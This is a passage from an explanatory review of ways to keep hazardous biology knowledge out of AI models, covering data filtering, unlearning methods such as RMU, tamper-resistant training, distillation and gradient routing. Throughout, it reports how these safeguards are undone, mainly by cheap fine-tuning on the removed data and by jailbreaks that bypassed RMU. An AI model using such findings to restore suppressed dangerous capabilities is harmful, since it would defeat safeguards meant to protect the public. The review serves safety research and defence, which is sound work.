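| 8 million | 0.01 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | $47 to $79 |

An increase of 0.26 in loss means the largest filtered model typically gave the correct amino acid about 23% less probability than its unfiltered counterpart did. On non-viral proteins, the filtered model's loss stayed within 0.006 of its unfiltered counterpart's at every model size.

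Other tests showed the same selectivity. The researchers compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation where 1 means perfect agreement. Filtering out all viral proteins lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's correlation by 0.124 on viral proteins and hardly changed it on others. It had no significant effect on this task in models with 150 million parameters or fewer. The filtering also made the larger models worse at predicting which distant parts of a viral protein touch when it folds.

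Filtering had more effect in larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and largest models, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much for other proteins. Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering also has more effect in larger language models, up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues saw the same trend up to 5 billion.

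The filter's effect varied widely between viruses, however. In the largest model with all viral proteins filtered out, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 78% of the increase in loss. The unfiltered models had performed best on this family, so filtering had the most room to worsen their performance there. At 650 million parameters, the same filter raised the loss by 0.36 on proteins from most human-infecting viruses, but by only 0.07 on those from pathogens on biosecurity control lists. A filter can therefore appear effective on average while having much less effect on the proteins of most concern.

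Fine-tuning on the removed proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, using at most 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the number used in pretraining. The recovered 650-million-parameter models became slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the gap that fine-tuning had closed on viral ones. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on data that the filter allowed, mutation measurements from non-viral proteins, also closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins, although an unfiltered model with the same extra training still performed better.

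Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is selective, but that someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data can undo it. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have widened the gap, which was still growing when they stopped. They also note that there may be ways to restore the capability with fewer resources, and that their tests measure performance on viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

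### Why protein models may differ from language models

Protein data is much easier to label. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can exclude viruses by looking up the species. This also makes the safeguard easier to undo, because anyone can find the excluded sequences in the same databases. Hazardous knowledge in text is harder to remove completely and harder for an attacker to collect, because it is scattered through papers, web pages and lecture notes.

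Model size also affects how hard it is to recover filtered knowledge. Specialised biological models are small and usually have public weights, so they are cheap to fine-tune. In the protein study, the recovery cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Larger protein models also needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, but Maiwald and colleagues describe this as contrary to Rathi and Radford's finding on language models, which makes the trend less certain.

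Filtering may also keep knowledge out of protein models more easily than out of language models. When the researchers removed only some viral families, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families, so it had not learned them well from the others. A language model can make up for missing data by drawing on textbooks, neighbouring fields and general reasoning. The protein study therefore can't establish how durable filtering would be in a frontier language model, but it does show that the effects of a selective filter can be reversed without much difficulty.

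### One training run for each profile

Filtering needs a separate training run for each capability profile, as in the case of the vetted laboratory, so N profiles take about N times as much computation as one. Reusing the filter's labels saves very little, because filtering makes up less than 1% of the computation.

If a developer wants to allow or withhold k domains independently, there are 2ᵏ possible profiles. In *Deep Ignorance*, one training run for a model with only 6.9 billion parameters required roughly 15,600 GPU-hours. At that rate, training models with and without virology would require about 31,000 GPU-hours, and training all 16 profiles for four domains would require about 250,000.

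A developer might avoid some of this cost by training one filtered model and fine-tuning a copy on the removed text for the laboratory. The protein results suggest this could work for small biological models, but there is less evidence that a language model would become as capable as one that had seen the text throughout training. Each profile would still need its own weights and testing. If the weights are public and the developer can restore the capability cheaply, anyone else with similar data can too, which would undermine the aim of filtering.

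Maiwald and colleagues instead suggest collecting the dangerous knowledge in a removable module during training, so that a single run serves both groups.

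## Unlearning after training, and how the knowledge returns

Post-hoc unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. It is far cheaper than filtering because the developer trains only one model in full, then makes a second version with a short round of fine-tuning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a division like the one in the opening case, with the unlearned version for the public and the original for approved users such as virology researchers.

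This only works if unlearning removes the knowledge from the public version. If it only suppresses the knowledge, so that ordinary questions don't bring it out, fine-tuning may restore it.

### Three unlearning objectives

Some methods change only the components that seem to hold the knowledge. The three methods below act more broadly. Each fine-tunes the model on forget data and retain data at the same time.

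**Gradient ascent with a retain term** runs ordinary training backwards on the forget data:

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L_forget and L_retain for the usual prediction losses on the two sets, and λ for the importance of the retain data. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting virology text badly, and this reward has no upper limit. A token's loss is 6.9 when the model gives it a probability of one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million, so the model can always improve its score by predicting the text even worse. Only the retain term limits the damage.

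**MaxEnt** makes the model maximally uncertain about forget data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, write it as:

L(θ) = L_uniform(θ) + L_retain(θ)

L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on forget data are from giving every token the same probability. In one standard form, it equals ln V − H for a single prediction, where V is the vocabulary size and H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ is the entropy of the token probabilities pᵢ. When all tokens are equally likely, entropy reaches its maximum, ln V, and L_uniform is zero. MaxEnt therefore has a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

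**RMU**, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

L_forget(θ) = average over forget tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain(θ) = average over retain tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers that the model computes for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's list at that layer. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which the researchers pick once and keep fixed, and c is a number that makes the target large. The double bars with the exponent give the squared length of the difference. Virology text therefore produces roughly the same large, meaningless list whatever its content, and later layers can't use it. The lists for other text stay close to the originals. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only three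 layers.

### What RMU achieved in 2024

Li and colleagues introduced RMU together with the WMDP benchmark. Their forget data for biology was research papers they had used to write the benchmark's questions, and their retain data was encyclopedia text. They tested three open-weight models, all far less capable than current frontier models.

| Model | WMDP biology, before and after | Lead over chance removed | MMLU, before and after |
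|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% to 31.2% | 84% | 58.1% to 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% to 30.7% | 89% | 72.6% to 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% to 34.0% | 82% | 68.2% to 67.1% |

This was a clear advance over three older methods. SCRUB, the most effective of them at lowering Zephyr-7B's biology score, only reduced it to 43.8% and also lowered the model's MMLU score by 6.9 points.

RMU lowered scores in related subjects by more than it lowered the MMLU average. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 68.1% to 63.2% on college biology and from 52.4% to 25.9% on virology, about the level of guessing. Li and colleagues treated the virology result as a fault, because those questions cover introductory material. They had also collected general biology papers as retain data, which should have made the method more precise. But RMU worked better with unrelated text, because training on papers close to the target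 retaught some of the knowledge RMU was supposed to remove.

RMU also damaged related knowledge outside biology. When researchers used it to remove international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, the model's score on those subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while its MMLU average dropped by only 4.1 points.

Unlearning can also make a model less reliable in everyday use. According to *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), a single token from the forget topic can make an RMU-type model malfunction on an otherwise harmless question. For example, a patient who mentions a virus in passing might get a garbled answer.

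### Testing for removal

Early tests of the unlearned models looked good. A linear probe, a simple classifier used to read answers from a model's internal activity, did only slightly better than chance on them. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on two questions. It jailbroke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The project's public page, the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, described unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

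When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text after unlearning, its score on the WMDP cybersecurity benchmark recovered. They acknowledged that their unlearning method did not stop people from restoring the knowledge in open-weight models.

A recovered score doesn't prove suppression, however, because fine-tuning on a subject can also teach it afresh. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules this out. It uses independent facts, which means that knowing some of them doesn't help anyone guess the others. The year of one historical event, for example, says almost nothing about the exact year of another. The test has three steps:

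1. Unlearn all the facts.
2. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of them.
3. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning can't have taught the model the remaining facts, so if the model answers questions about them correctly, the information must have been in its weights all along.

Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B. Their facts came from the dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. They tried RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient ascent with a retain term, and only counted runs in which accuracy on the retain data fell by 5% or less. After the fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning.

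The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back because it doesn't subtract lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an unlearned model with an 88% recovery rate would score 52.8%. But a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which counts as a recovery rate of 42%. After subtracting chance from both scores, the unlearned model would have regained about 79% of the original's lead over guessing.

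Fine-tuning brought back much of the model's knowledge of dates even after Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain data fell to 25%.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach the model by fine-tuning before removing them. Recovery stayed below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but it was high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts superficially, which makes those facts easier to erase than facts from pretraining. If they are right, a method can do well on a benchmark of invented facts and still fail on virology, which a model learns in pretraining.

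The test could miss hidden knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different place, because training on some facts wouldn't reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger built a model that came closer to this case by hiding some birthdays while keeping others. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays rose from 35% to 83% after the fine-tuning, but they are unsure how well this result applies to more natural examples. The test also can't measure skills, because nobody can divide an ability such as coding or laboratory troubleshooting into independent pieces.

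Łucki and colleagues (2024) also found that unlearned models are vulnerable to attacks that would fail if the information were gone.

### Why the knowledge comes back

The knowledge probably returns because unlearning changes how a model expresses it but leaves most of the weights that encode it in place. RMU is the clearest example. It changes only three layers, so whatever the other layers store is still there, and further training only has to undo the scrambling. *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reaches the same conclusion.

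Lee and colleagues tested the explanation directly. They trained a model of 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the knowledge to remove. As a baseline, they trained a second model on the English alone. Then they trained two students to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages:

- One student started from the weights of the bilingual model.
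- The other started from random weights.

Both students matched the English-only model almost perfectly, so no one could have told them apart by their predictions. When the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the student that started with the bilingual weights learned it quickly, while the one that started with random weights took about as long as the English-only model. A second experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

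This is strong evidence because the students differed only in their starting weights. It also means that choosing better target outputs wouldn't fix unlearning. The best possible target is the output of a model that never learned Korean, and after the bilingual model was trained to match it, its knowledge of Korean was still easy to recover.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in newer methods. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, they tested a range of methods on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. With every method, fine-tuning on twenty of the forgotten examples substantially restored the model's answers to other forgotten examples. Invented facts therefore also came back, although the birthday experiment had suggested they were easier to erase.

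Yin and colleagues trace this to the point at which unlearning stops. They measured how strongly a model favours the correct answer, testing 14 methods in 42 combinations of method and model size. In 41 of them, the unlearned model still had a stronger preference for the correct answer than the reference model did. Many forget losses stop lowering this preference once the model's output looks sufficiently wrong, while the retain term keeps raising it. The researchers propose an extra term that continues to lower the preference until it matches the reference model's.

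Fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning by accident, according to work reviewed in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026). That paper describes the mechanism as poorly understood, while *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures to syntax.

Suppression may be useful in a closed model. Li and colleagues designed RMU for that setting, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making knowledge hard enough to reach. But it is difficult to tell how hard the knowledge is to reach. RMU resisted automated jailbreaks well, yet people later bypassed it with jailbreaks they wrote by hand.

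### Training against the attack

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer could prepare the model for fine-tuning in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR that does this. It starts from a model that has already gone through some form of unlearning and repeats a cycle:

1. Simulate several attacks by fine-tuning the current model on hazardous-domain text for a few steps.
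2. Measure how well each attack worked.
3. Adjust the weights from before the attacks so that the same attacks would work less well, while preserving performance on retain data.

The objective is to minimise:

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, L_TR for a loss that is low when the attack has failed, and E for the average over attacks, while λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each of the two parts counts.

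The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for a high prediction loss after an attack, it learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Rewarding high entropy, as MaxEnt does, eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

They then tested the result against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which were not used in training. TAR resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and did far better than 12 other safeguards with similar general ability. It also takes a lot of compute. Each update needs about K × s extra training steps for K simulated attacks of s steps each, although the researchers use a shortcut to reduce this.

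The results don't show that TAR removes knowledge, because a model could keep the knowledge and only become hard to fine-tune in the ways its developers anticipated. Tamirisa and colleagues assumed an attacker who might stop after about 500 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models for up to 10,000. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper itself shows a weakness to parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They also tested RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning, and after trying a wide range of training settings, they got the protected model to do as well as a fine-tuned original.

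TAR's developers did not test it against jailbreaks. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that simple, well-known attacks of this kind get past recent open-weight defences.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Another possible remedy is to distill the unlearned model into a new model with random starting weights. Distillation trains the new model, called the student, to reproduce the predictions of the unlearned model, called the teacher. The student should pick up the teacher's behaviour without the knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights.

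Lee and colleagues used gradient ascent, MaxEnt and RMU to unlearn a skill, then distilled each resulting model into a student. Each student relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly than its teacher, and some almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The students' robustness depended on the quality of their teachers. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt left 80% accuracy on the wanted problems and 1.3% on the unwanted ones, while RMU left 62% and 6.8%, and the RMU model's student was less robust.

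Distillation also needs far fewer labels than filtering. The researchers used labelled examples amounting to 0.01% of the pretraining data, enough to apply unlearning to the teacher. The rest of the text can include the target domain because the student learns from the teacher's suppressed predictions rather than the text itself.

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

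θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a set of random weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. At α = 0 nothing changes, and when both α and β are 1, the student starts from scratch. More damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, but the arithmetic skills needed at least 0.55.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. The true saving is probably smaller, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and in each step the teacher must process the text too. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much compute as running the model, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third. That would raise the range to roughly 80–107%. A developer who already plans to distil a large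 model into a cheaper one would use most of this compute anyway, and would only need to add the unlearning.

The evidence from a realistic case is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on WMDP against seven kinds of relearning attack. It made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant in biology and cybersecurity. But MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability. The researchers attribute this to too little repair, because they distilled on text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. They expect developers with more compute to do better, but they did not test this.

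Korean and English are also much easier to tell apart than virology and immunology. Distillation passes on the teacher model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so a student model distilled from the unlearned Zephyr-7B would presumably do badly at introductory virology too.

Like filtering, distillation produces separate weights for each capability profile. For the 16 profiles in the earlier four-domain example, a developer would train one full model and distil 15 others. Each distillation takes 60–80% of a full training run, so the total would be equivalent to 10 to 13 full runs, compared with 16 for filtering.

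## Gradient routing: training knowledge into parameters that can be deleted

Unlearning and distillation both start from a model whose virology knowledge is already mixed into the rest of its weights. Gradient routing is applied earlier, during training. The developer chooses which parameters certain training data can update, and so decides in advance where the virology knowledge should go and can delete those parameters later.

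Suppose the developer has set aside a small module in every layer for virology. A training step on a virology paper then has three parts:

1. **Forward pass.** The model predicts each next token of the paper using the whole network, including the module.
2. **Backward pass.** The training program calculates how each parameter affected the loss.
3. **Update.** The program changes the parameters in the module and leaves all the others as they were.

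In its simplest form, this adds one factor to the ordinary training rule:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η · mᵢ(x) · ∂L(x)/∂θᵢ

Here x is the text, θᵢ is one parameter, and the mask mᵢ(x) is 1 if the text may change that parameter and 0 if it may not. In ordinary training, every mask is 1. After training, the developer deletes the module.

The whole network takes part in the forward pass, so the module can use the grammar and general biology stored elsewhere and only has to add what is specific to virology. But if the module is also active on ordinary text during training, the other parameters can come to depend on it, and ablating it then damages the model's other capabilities too.

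### Trees, viruses and digits

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. Their most thorough test used a model with 28 million parameters and 400,000 children's stories. The forget data was every story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added 64 neurons to each of the first five MLP layers, routed the forget data to these neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then repaired the model by fine-tuning it briefly on 64 other stories.

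The routing applied to individual words rather than whole stories. It was strongest for "tree" and weaker for "bird", while "the" updated the network as usual. In a story about friends searching for a lost toy, the ablated model left out the noun after "big": "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

The researchers then hid some of the labels, so some tree stories counted as ordinary text. At every level of partial labelling, gradient routing raised the loss on tree stories more than data filtering did. An online essay, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, reports an increase of about 0.5 for routing and 0.3 for filtering when half the tree stories had labels. Routing also made the model worse at ordinary stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed data.

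When all the hazardous documents were labeled, however, filtering resisted fine-tuning best, and routing did only about as well as RMU after the researchers corrected for its general damage to the model. The case for gradient routing therefore depends on how many hazardous documents a developer fails to label.

Cloud and colleagues also tried the method on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They chose 20 tokens, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After ablating those neurons, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general educational web text. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two documents from the WMDP biology collection and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other documents from that collection.

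| Text | Loss before ablation | After ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology text | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Same text, not counting the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 (+0.032) |

After retraining, the model typically gave the correct token about 17% less probability than before on the biology text and about 3% less on general text. The second row shows that the model had lost more than the 20 routed words.

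However, ablation alone raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on the biology text (by 1.69), so the rest of the model had come to rely heavily on the deleted neurons. The loss increase became larger on biology text only after retraining, and the retraining was uneven, with 32 steps of varied web text but only two biology documents, repeated ten times. When a reader pointed this out, the researchers retrained the model on its ordinary training mix. The loss on general text then almost returned to its original value, while the loss on biology text stayed about 0.1 above its own. They did not train a filtered model for comparison, so the result can't show how much virology remained.

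Routing can also fail to separate knowledge that a network would naturally share. Cloud and colleagues tried to split an autoencoder's code for handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one half and 5 to 9 in the other. When they tried to rebuild all the digits from the second half alone, the average error was 0.33 for 0 to 4 and 0.07 for 5 to 9. This separation required a penalty that pushed the numbers in the code towards zero. Without the penalty, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.08.

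### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published an improved version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their largest model, which had 254 million parameters, the module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. In total, the module had about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7% of the model.

SGTM sorts the training text into three classes and treats each differently:

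| Class of text | Forward pass | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forget: the classifier is confident that it belongs to the target domain | Whole network | Only the module |
| Retain: the classifier is confident that it does not | Module set to zero | Everything except the module |
| Unlabelled: all other text | Whole network | All parameters |

Setting the module to zero on retain text trains the rest of the network to work without it, which limits the damage from ablation. The retain class can be small. In the Wikipedia experiment, it held 10% of the non-biology articles, and the other 90% went into the unlabelled class.

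The other main change concerns what the mask acts on. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the numbers that neurons pass to one another. SGTM masks the gradients of parameters. A chain of three weights shows why this matters:

x = w₀z,  a = w₁x,  y = w₂a

Here z is an input, a is the activation of one neuron, and y is what that neuron passes on. If g stands for ∂L/∂y, the effect of the output on the loss, the gradients of the three weights are:

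∂L/∂w₂ = g · a

∂L/∂w₁ = g · w₂ · x

∂L/∂w₀ = g · w₂ · w₁ · z

Suppose the text is about virology and the neuron lies outside the module. Its weights w₁ and w₂ should stay fixed, while w₀, which belongs to the part of the module in an earlier layer, should be updated. Masking the activation gradient means setting ∂L/∂a to zero. This also cancels the gradient of w₀, which has to pass through a. It leaves the gradient of w₂ unchanged, so training still stores some virology knowledge in a weight that the developer will keep.

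SGTM calculates all three gradients in full, discards those for w₁ and w₂, and updates w₀ with its correct gradient. In a real layer, w₀ would affect thousands of neurons, nearly all of them outside the module, so masking activations could remove much of what the module needs in order to learn.

When Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model with the original method, its final losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered data had reached 20% of the way through training.

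A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* expected gradients to flow back through the module and teach the same knowledge to earlier layers, where it would survive ablation. The original method allows this because it masks only some layers. SGTM also addresses this problem. It masks every layer by default, so labelled virology text changes almost nothing that the developer will keep. Unlabelled virology text can still change any parameter.

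### Measuring leakage

Leakage is target-domain knowledge that ends up in parameters the developer will keep. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues used the bilingual children's stories from their filtering test, again with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The dataset had 466 million tokens of English stories and 718 million tokens of their Spanish translations. Because the researchers knew the language of every story, they could choose exactly how much Spanish to leave unlabelled.

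They measured leakage in three steps:

1. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish.
2. They trained a model with SGTM, left some of the Spanish unlabelled, ablated the module and measured the loss on Spanish.
3. They estimated how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss.

Leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run

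In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or about 144 million tokens. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7%

Data filtering always has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because any text the filter misses trains the whole network. SGTM's leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more.

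This protection made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model ended with nearly the same Spanish loss as a perfectly filtered model. But its final English loss only matched the loss that a model trained with a 99% effective filter had reached after 80% of its training.

Shilov and colleagues also varied how much Spanish the classifier missed and how much English it wrongly marked as Spanish. Filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when the classifier missed none of it. SGTM's advantage was especially large when the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Models trained with filtering were better at English in most of these tests, though the gap narrowed as the classifier got worse.

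The unlabelled Spanish stories in these tests were chosen at random, so they closely resembled the labelled ones. A real virology classifier would be more likely to miss unusual documents, such as a lecture that avoids technical terms. The module might capture less of the knowledge in those documents, and the 0.7% figure doesn't measure that.

### Why unlabelled text ends up in the module

Leakage is low even though unlabelled Spanish text can change every parameter. Cloud and colleagues had proposed an explanation in 2024, which they called absorption. Labelled text first builds features in the module that are useful for the whole target domain. These features then help the model predict unlabelled text from the same domain, which leaves less for the other parameters to learn.

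The last step follows from how the loss works. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and s the score that the model assigns to that token before it turns scores into probabilities. Then:

L = −ln p

∂L/∂s = p − 1

If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01, the size of this gradient is 0.99, and training pushes hard on every parameter that could raise the word's score. If the module has already raised the probability to 0.9, the size falls to 0.1, and training pushes the remaining parameters much less toward predicting the word.

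Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption in a model trained on the bilingual stories with correct labels. They turned off all masking, gave the model new stories and measured how strongly each story would change each group of parameters. They divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters, |∇θ|/|θ|, to compare a small module with the rest of the network, which is much larger.

Spanish stories updated the module much more strongly than English stories did. They also changed the module more, relative to its size, than they changed the rest of the network. So the target text mainly updated the module even without a mask directing it there, as absorption predicts.

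The evidence is weaker for the parameters outside the module. English stories changed them only slightly more than Spanish stories did. The leakage test found that very little Spanish had leaked into them, although much should have if only gradient size mattered. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, but they did not measure it.

Two of the 2024 experiments support the same explanation. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one of the numbers in the list the model keeps for each token. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that number included "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Berkeley", with "almonds" and "Schwarzenegger" further down the ranking. The researchers had not routed any of these.

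The other experiment used the tree stories to test a design called DEMix, which gives each MLP layer one sub-network for forget data and another for retain data, and uses only one at a time. Unlabelled tree stories went through the retain sub-network while the forget sub-network was inactive, so the retain sub-network had to learn about trees itself. Deleting the forget sub-network made the model worse at tree stories only when every tree story was labelled. Absorption seems to require that the module take part in predicting unlabelled text.

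### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Two languages are easy to separate, so Shilov and colleagues also tested SGTM on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. The dataset had 3.7 billion tokens, of which about 137 million (3.7%) came from articles that Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled as biology. The researchers added no labelling errors because the labels were already imperfect. Each article had only one topic label, so a medical article could contain a lot of biology without being labelled as biology.

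They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on neighbouring subjects. They trained every model for the same number of steps.

The researchers expressed the results as a compute penalty, which is the percentage less training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model would need only 95% of the compute. To estimate the penalty, they trained ordinary models of four sizes and fitted the curve ℓ = αC^(−β), where ℓ is the loss and C is the compute. The aim is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

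| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology. An ordinary model would need about 1% of the compute to match SGTM's biology loss, compared with about 5% to match the weak filter's. Masking causes SGTM's penalty on general knowledge, which the researchers put at 5% to 6%. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because their training data had more text on culture, geography and history in place of the deleted articles.

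The middle column is harder to judge because SGTM kept more medicine and chemistry knowledge than the strict filter but much less than the weak one. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM still offers the better trade-off, because whenever an SGTM model and a filtered model were equally good at these neighbouring subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology. But that comparison uses models from different points in training. Among the finished models, the weakly filtered one was far better at medicine than the SGTM model and had also lost most of its biology knowledge, so a developer who mainly cared about medicine could reasonably prefer it.

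Shilov and colleagues answer that small models make filtering look better than it would be in practice. A frontier model learns more from each example, so the few hazardous documents a filter misses could matter more. They did not test this on larger models. When they repeated the experiment with military topics instead of biology, they saw similar results.

### Is the knowledge gone, or is the model just worse?

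A high loss on biology can overstate how much knowledge ablation removed, because the ablated model might be giving a few words extremely low probabilities, which would raise the average. To correct for this, the researchers adjusted the overall likelihood of each word in the vocabulary before measuring the loss, and did the same for the filtered models. They also looked at individual tokens and found that SGTM raised the loss moderately across many of them, without a small group of extreme values.

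They then put the SGTM model through the same relearning test as the filtered and RMU models, fine-tuning all the parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The SGTM model took 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's loss on biology, the same number as the strictly filtered model, while the RMU model took 50. Those 350 steps used two thirds as many biology tokens as the whole dataset contained.

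The SGTM model was also slightly worse at general knowledge than the filtered models, so it might have relearned biology slowly just because it was weaker. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier versions of the filtered models on biology. These versions, saved after 8,500 and 8,000 of about 9,700 training steps, were about as good at general knowledge as the finished SGTM model. In this comparison, SGTM recovered about as slowly as the weakly filtered model and stayed behind the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps of fine-tuning.

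General weakness therefore doesn't explain the result. But the check also showed that SGTM's biology loss fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at the start of fine-tuning, before the two followed the same path. The researchers take this to mean that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

They describe the work as a proof of concept and list several limits:

- Their models had at most 254 million parameters and used a simpler design than many current models, which have a mixture-of-experts structure.
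- Biology made up almost 4% of the Wikipedia text, probably a larger share than hazardous material has in real training data.
- The models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful scores, so the results rest on loss and do not show whether a model could still perform a dangerous task.
- Someone could still put the missing information in the prompt, as with a filtered model.

### The model with the module left on

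A vetted laboratory would use the model before ablation, so that version has to be good at biology. With SGTM's default settings, however, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. One likely reason is that biology articles could update only 1.7% of the parameters. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* warns that a model with a small module may also have to store the surplus knowledge elsewhere.

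Shilov and colleagues got a better balance by relaxing the masks. They let biology text also update the embeddings (the initial lists of numbers that represent each token) and the weights that carry the MLP neurons' output onwards. They also enlarged the module from 64 to 256 neurons per layer.

| Settings | Biology penalty, module on | Biology penalty, module deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 85% | 99% |
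| Relaxed masks, larger module | 30% | 88% |

With the relaxed settings and the module on, the penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was only 3%, and general knowledge was about 1% better than in an ordinary model. However, the public version retained more biological knowledge than the weakly filtered model. Its penalty on biology was 88%, compared with 95% for the weak filter, so an ordinary model would need 12% of the compute to match the public version and 5% to match the filtered model.

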